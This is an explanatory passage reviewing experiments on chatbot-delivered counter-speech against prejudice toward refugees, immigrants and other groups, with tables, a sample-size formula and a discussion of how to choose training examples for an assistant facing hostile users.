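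Facts work better against some prejudices than others. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of chat with a neutral one. The chatbot corrected misconceptions, interviewed people about their views, encouraged empathy or put people in a refugee's place through role-play. The table shows the increase over the neutral chat, in percentage points, in willingness to support refugees and in approval of policies that help them.

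| Chat | UK, support | UK, policies | Kenya, support | Kenya, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting misconceptions | 1.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Interview | 2.9 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Empathy | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Role-play | 9.7 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 6.0 |

The four figures of 1.3 or below aren't statistically significant. Role-play increased support the most in both countries, while corrections had little effect in Britain. In the British study, the empathy chat wasn't significantly more effective than a flyer with arguments about refugees. None of the chats changed how people perceived refugees, for instance as a threat. In a third experiment, the effect after two weeks was weaker and not significant (p = 0.070). The British participants leaned slightly left on average, so probably few of them were hostile users. An assistant can't easily use role-play, because someone who has just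 insulted refugees is unlikely to agree to take the role of a refugee.

The same gap between thought and action appears in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (2026), an experiment with 658 white American adults. GPT-4o described Latin American immigrants to some participants as fellow Americans and to others as both Latine and American. Both descriptions made participants less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, which was associated with greater willingness to act on their behalf. The researchers stress that a change in how people categorise others is not yet a change in behaviour.

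### Extremist audiences

None of the experiments above recruited committed extremists. Chung and colleagues describe a few studies that come closer, with mixed results. Carthy and Sarma (2021) found that correcting false claims in extremist material made participants see violence as more legitimate. Having participants argue against terrorist rhetoric themselves worked best. On Facebook, Saltman and colleagues (2021) found that counter-speech helped only the people at higher risk, and they saw no sign of the increased radicalisation that others have reported.

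An assistant could borrow the first idea by asking an extremist user to make the strongest case against their own position. Existing counter-speech datasets don't seem designed to train models to do this, because their writers supply the counter-arguments themselves. A committed believer might refuse, or use the exercise to practise rebutting critics.

### Why the results conflict

The encouraging results come mostly from experiments in which volunteers had private conversations and were asked what they believed, while the discouraging results come mostly from experiments in which people who had just posted abuse received public replies and had their behavior tracked. Because these differences usually occur together, it is hard to tell which matters most.

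*Taming toxic talk* helps to separate them. Its conversations were private, like the ones about conspiracy theories, but its participants were offenders and it measured their behaviour. It found no change, so making a conversation private evidently isn't enough. A private chat removes the audience that a bigot might be performing for, but also the embarrassment that may lead people to delete a post.

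The choice of participants probably matters a lot, because someone who signs up for a study has agreed to read what the chatbot writes and has little reason to start a fight. The outcome being measured also matters. A person can believe less firmly that Jews control the banks and still insult people when angry, because toxic comments depend on mood, habit and who else is in the thread, which a 20-minute chat can do little to change.

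Behaviour is also harder to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a simple experiment with two equal groups needs about this many people in each:

n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Debunking changed antisemitic beliefs by 0.64 standard deviations, an effect that about 38 people per group would be enough to detect. Empathy changed xenophobic tweets by only 0.1, which would take about 1,570 people per group to detect. Foote and colleagues had 893 people across seven groups. Measuring each person before and after made their experiment more sensitive, but it could still have missed an effect of 0.1. Their result is therefore strong evidence against a large change in behaviour but only weak evidence against a small one.

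### What this means for choosing training examples

A developer who wants to train on effective replies has to define "effective", and different definitions can select different replies. Raters often like tailored replies, as Cima and colleagues' raters did, and evaluators in *Contextualized Counterspeech* (2024) found some of them particularly persuasive. On X, tailoring had no clear effect, and the fixed warning was followed by the fewest hateful posts. A dataset selected by ratings would therefore favour tailored replies, while one selected by recipients' later behaviour might consist mostly of stock warnings. Such warnings suit a private chat badly, so selecting replies by how people behave in public afterwards can produce the wrong training data for an assistant.

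A person's later behaviour is also a poor label for whether a single reply worked. In the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, 8.7% of people deleted their tweet after an appeal to perspective, but so did 5.1% of those who received no reply. If the appeals stopped nobody from deleting, about 59% of the deletions that followed them would have happened anyway. A training set of replies that were followed by deletion would then consist mostly of replies that didn't cause it.

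Another flaw in choosing transcripts in which the user ends up reflecting on their behaviour is that this favours easy users. Suppose 100 mildly rude people and 100 very hostile ones talk to the same bot, and 40 of the first group and 5 of the second end up reflecting on their behaviour. Of the 45 selected conversations, 40 come from mildly rude people. A model trained on them would learn what to say to someone who is nearly ready to apologise, but would see very few of the very hostile users it was supposed to learn to handle.

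A score based on behaviour can also reward a reply that drives people away, much as training towards calmer continuations can reward agreeing with a bigot. Behaviour is more useful for comparing styles of reply than for labelling individual examples, because a developer can average the results across people with similar histories. Human judges would still need to check whether the replies were accurate and challenged the hateful claim. Researchers could also measure behaviour sooner and more cheaply. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tested whether people who had just talked to a chatbot from the other political side were more willing to enter a real conversation across party lines.

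Some people will object to any assistant that tries to change its users. Cima and colleagues warn that the techniques behind personalised counter-speech could also be used for political manipulation, and they recommend disclosing the use of AI and limiting how much a system profiles people. The objection is strongest when an assistant uses what it knows about someone to steer them without telling them, and much weaker when it openly explains to a user why their claim about Muslims is false.

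The behavioural experiments compared counter-speech with no reply, which isn't an option for an assistant. They can't show whether counter-speech changes hostile users more than a refusal does, and that is the comparison that matters most for training.
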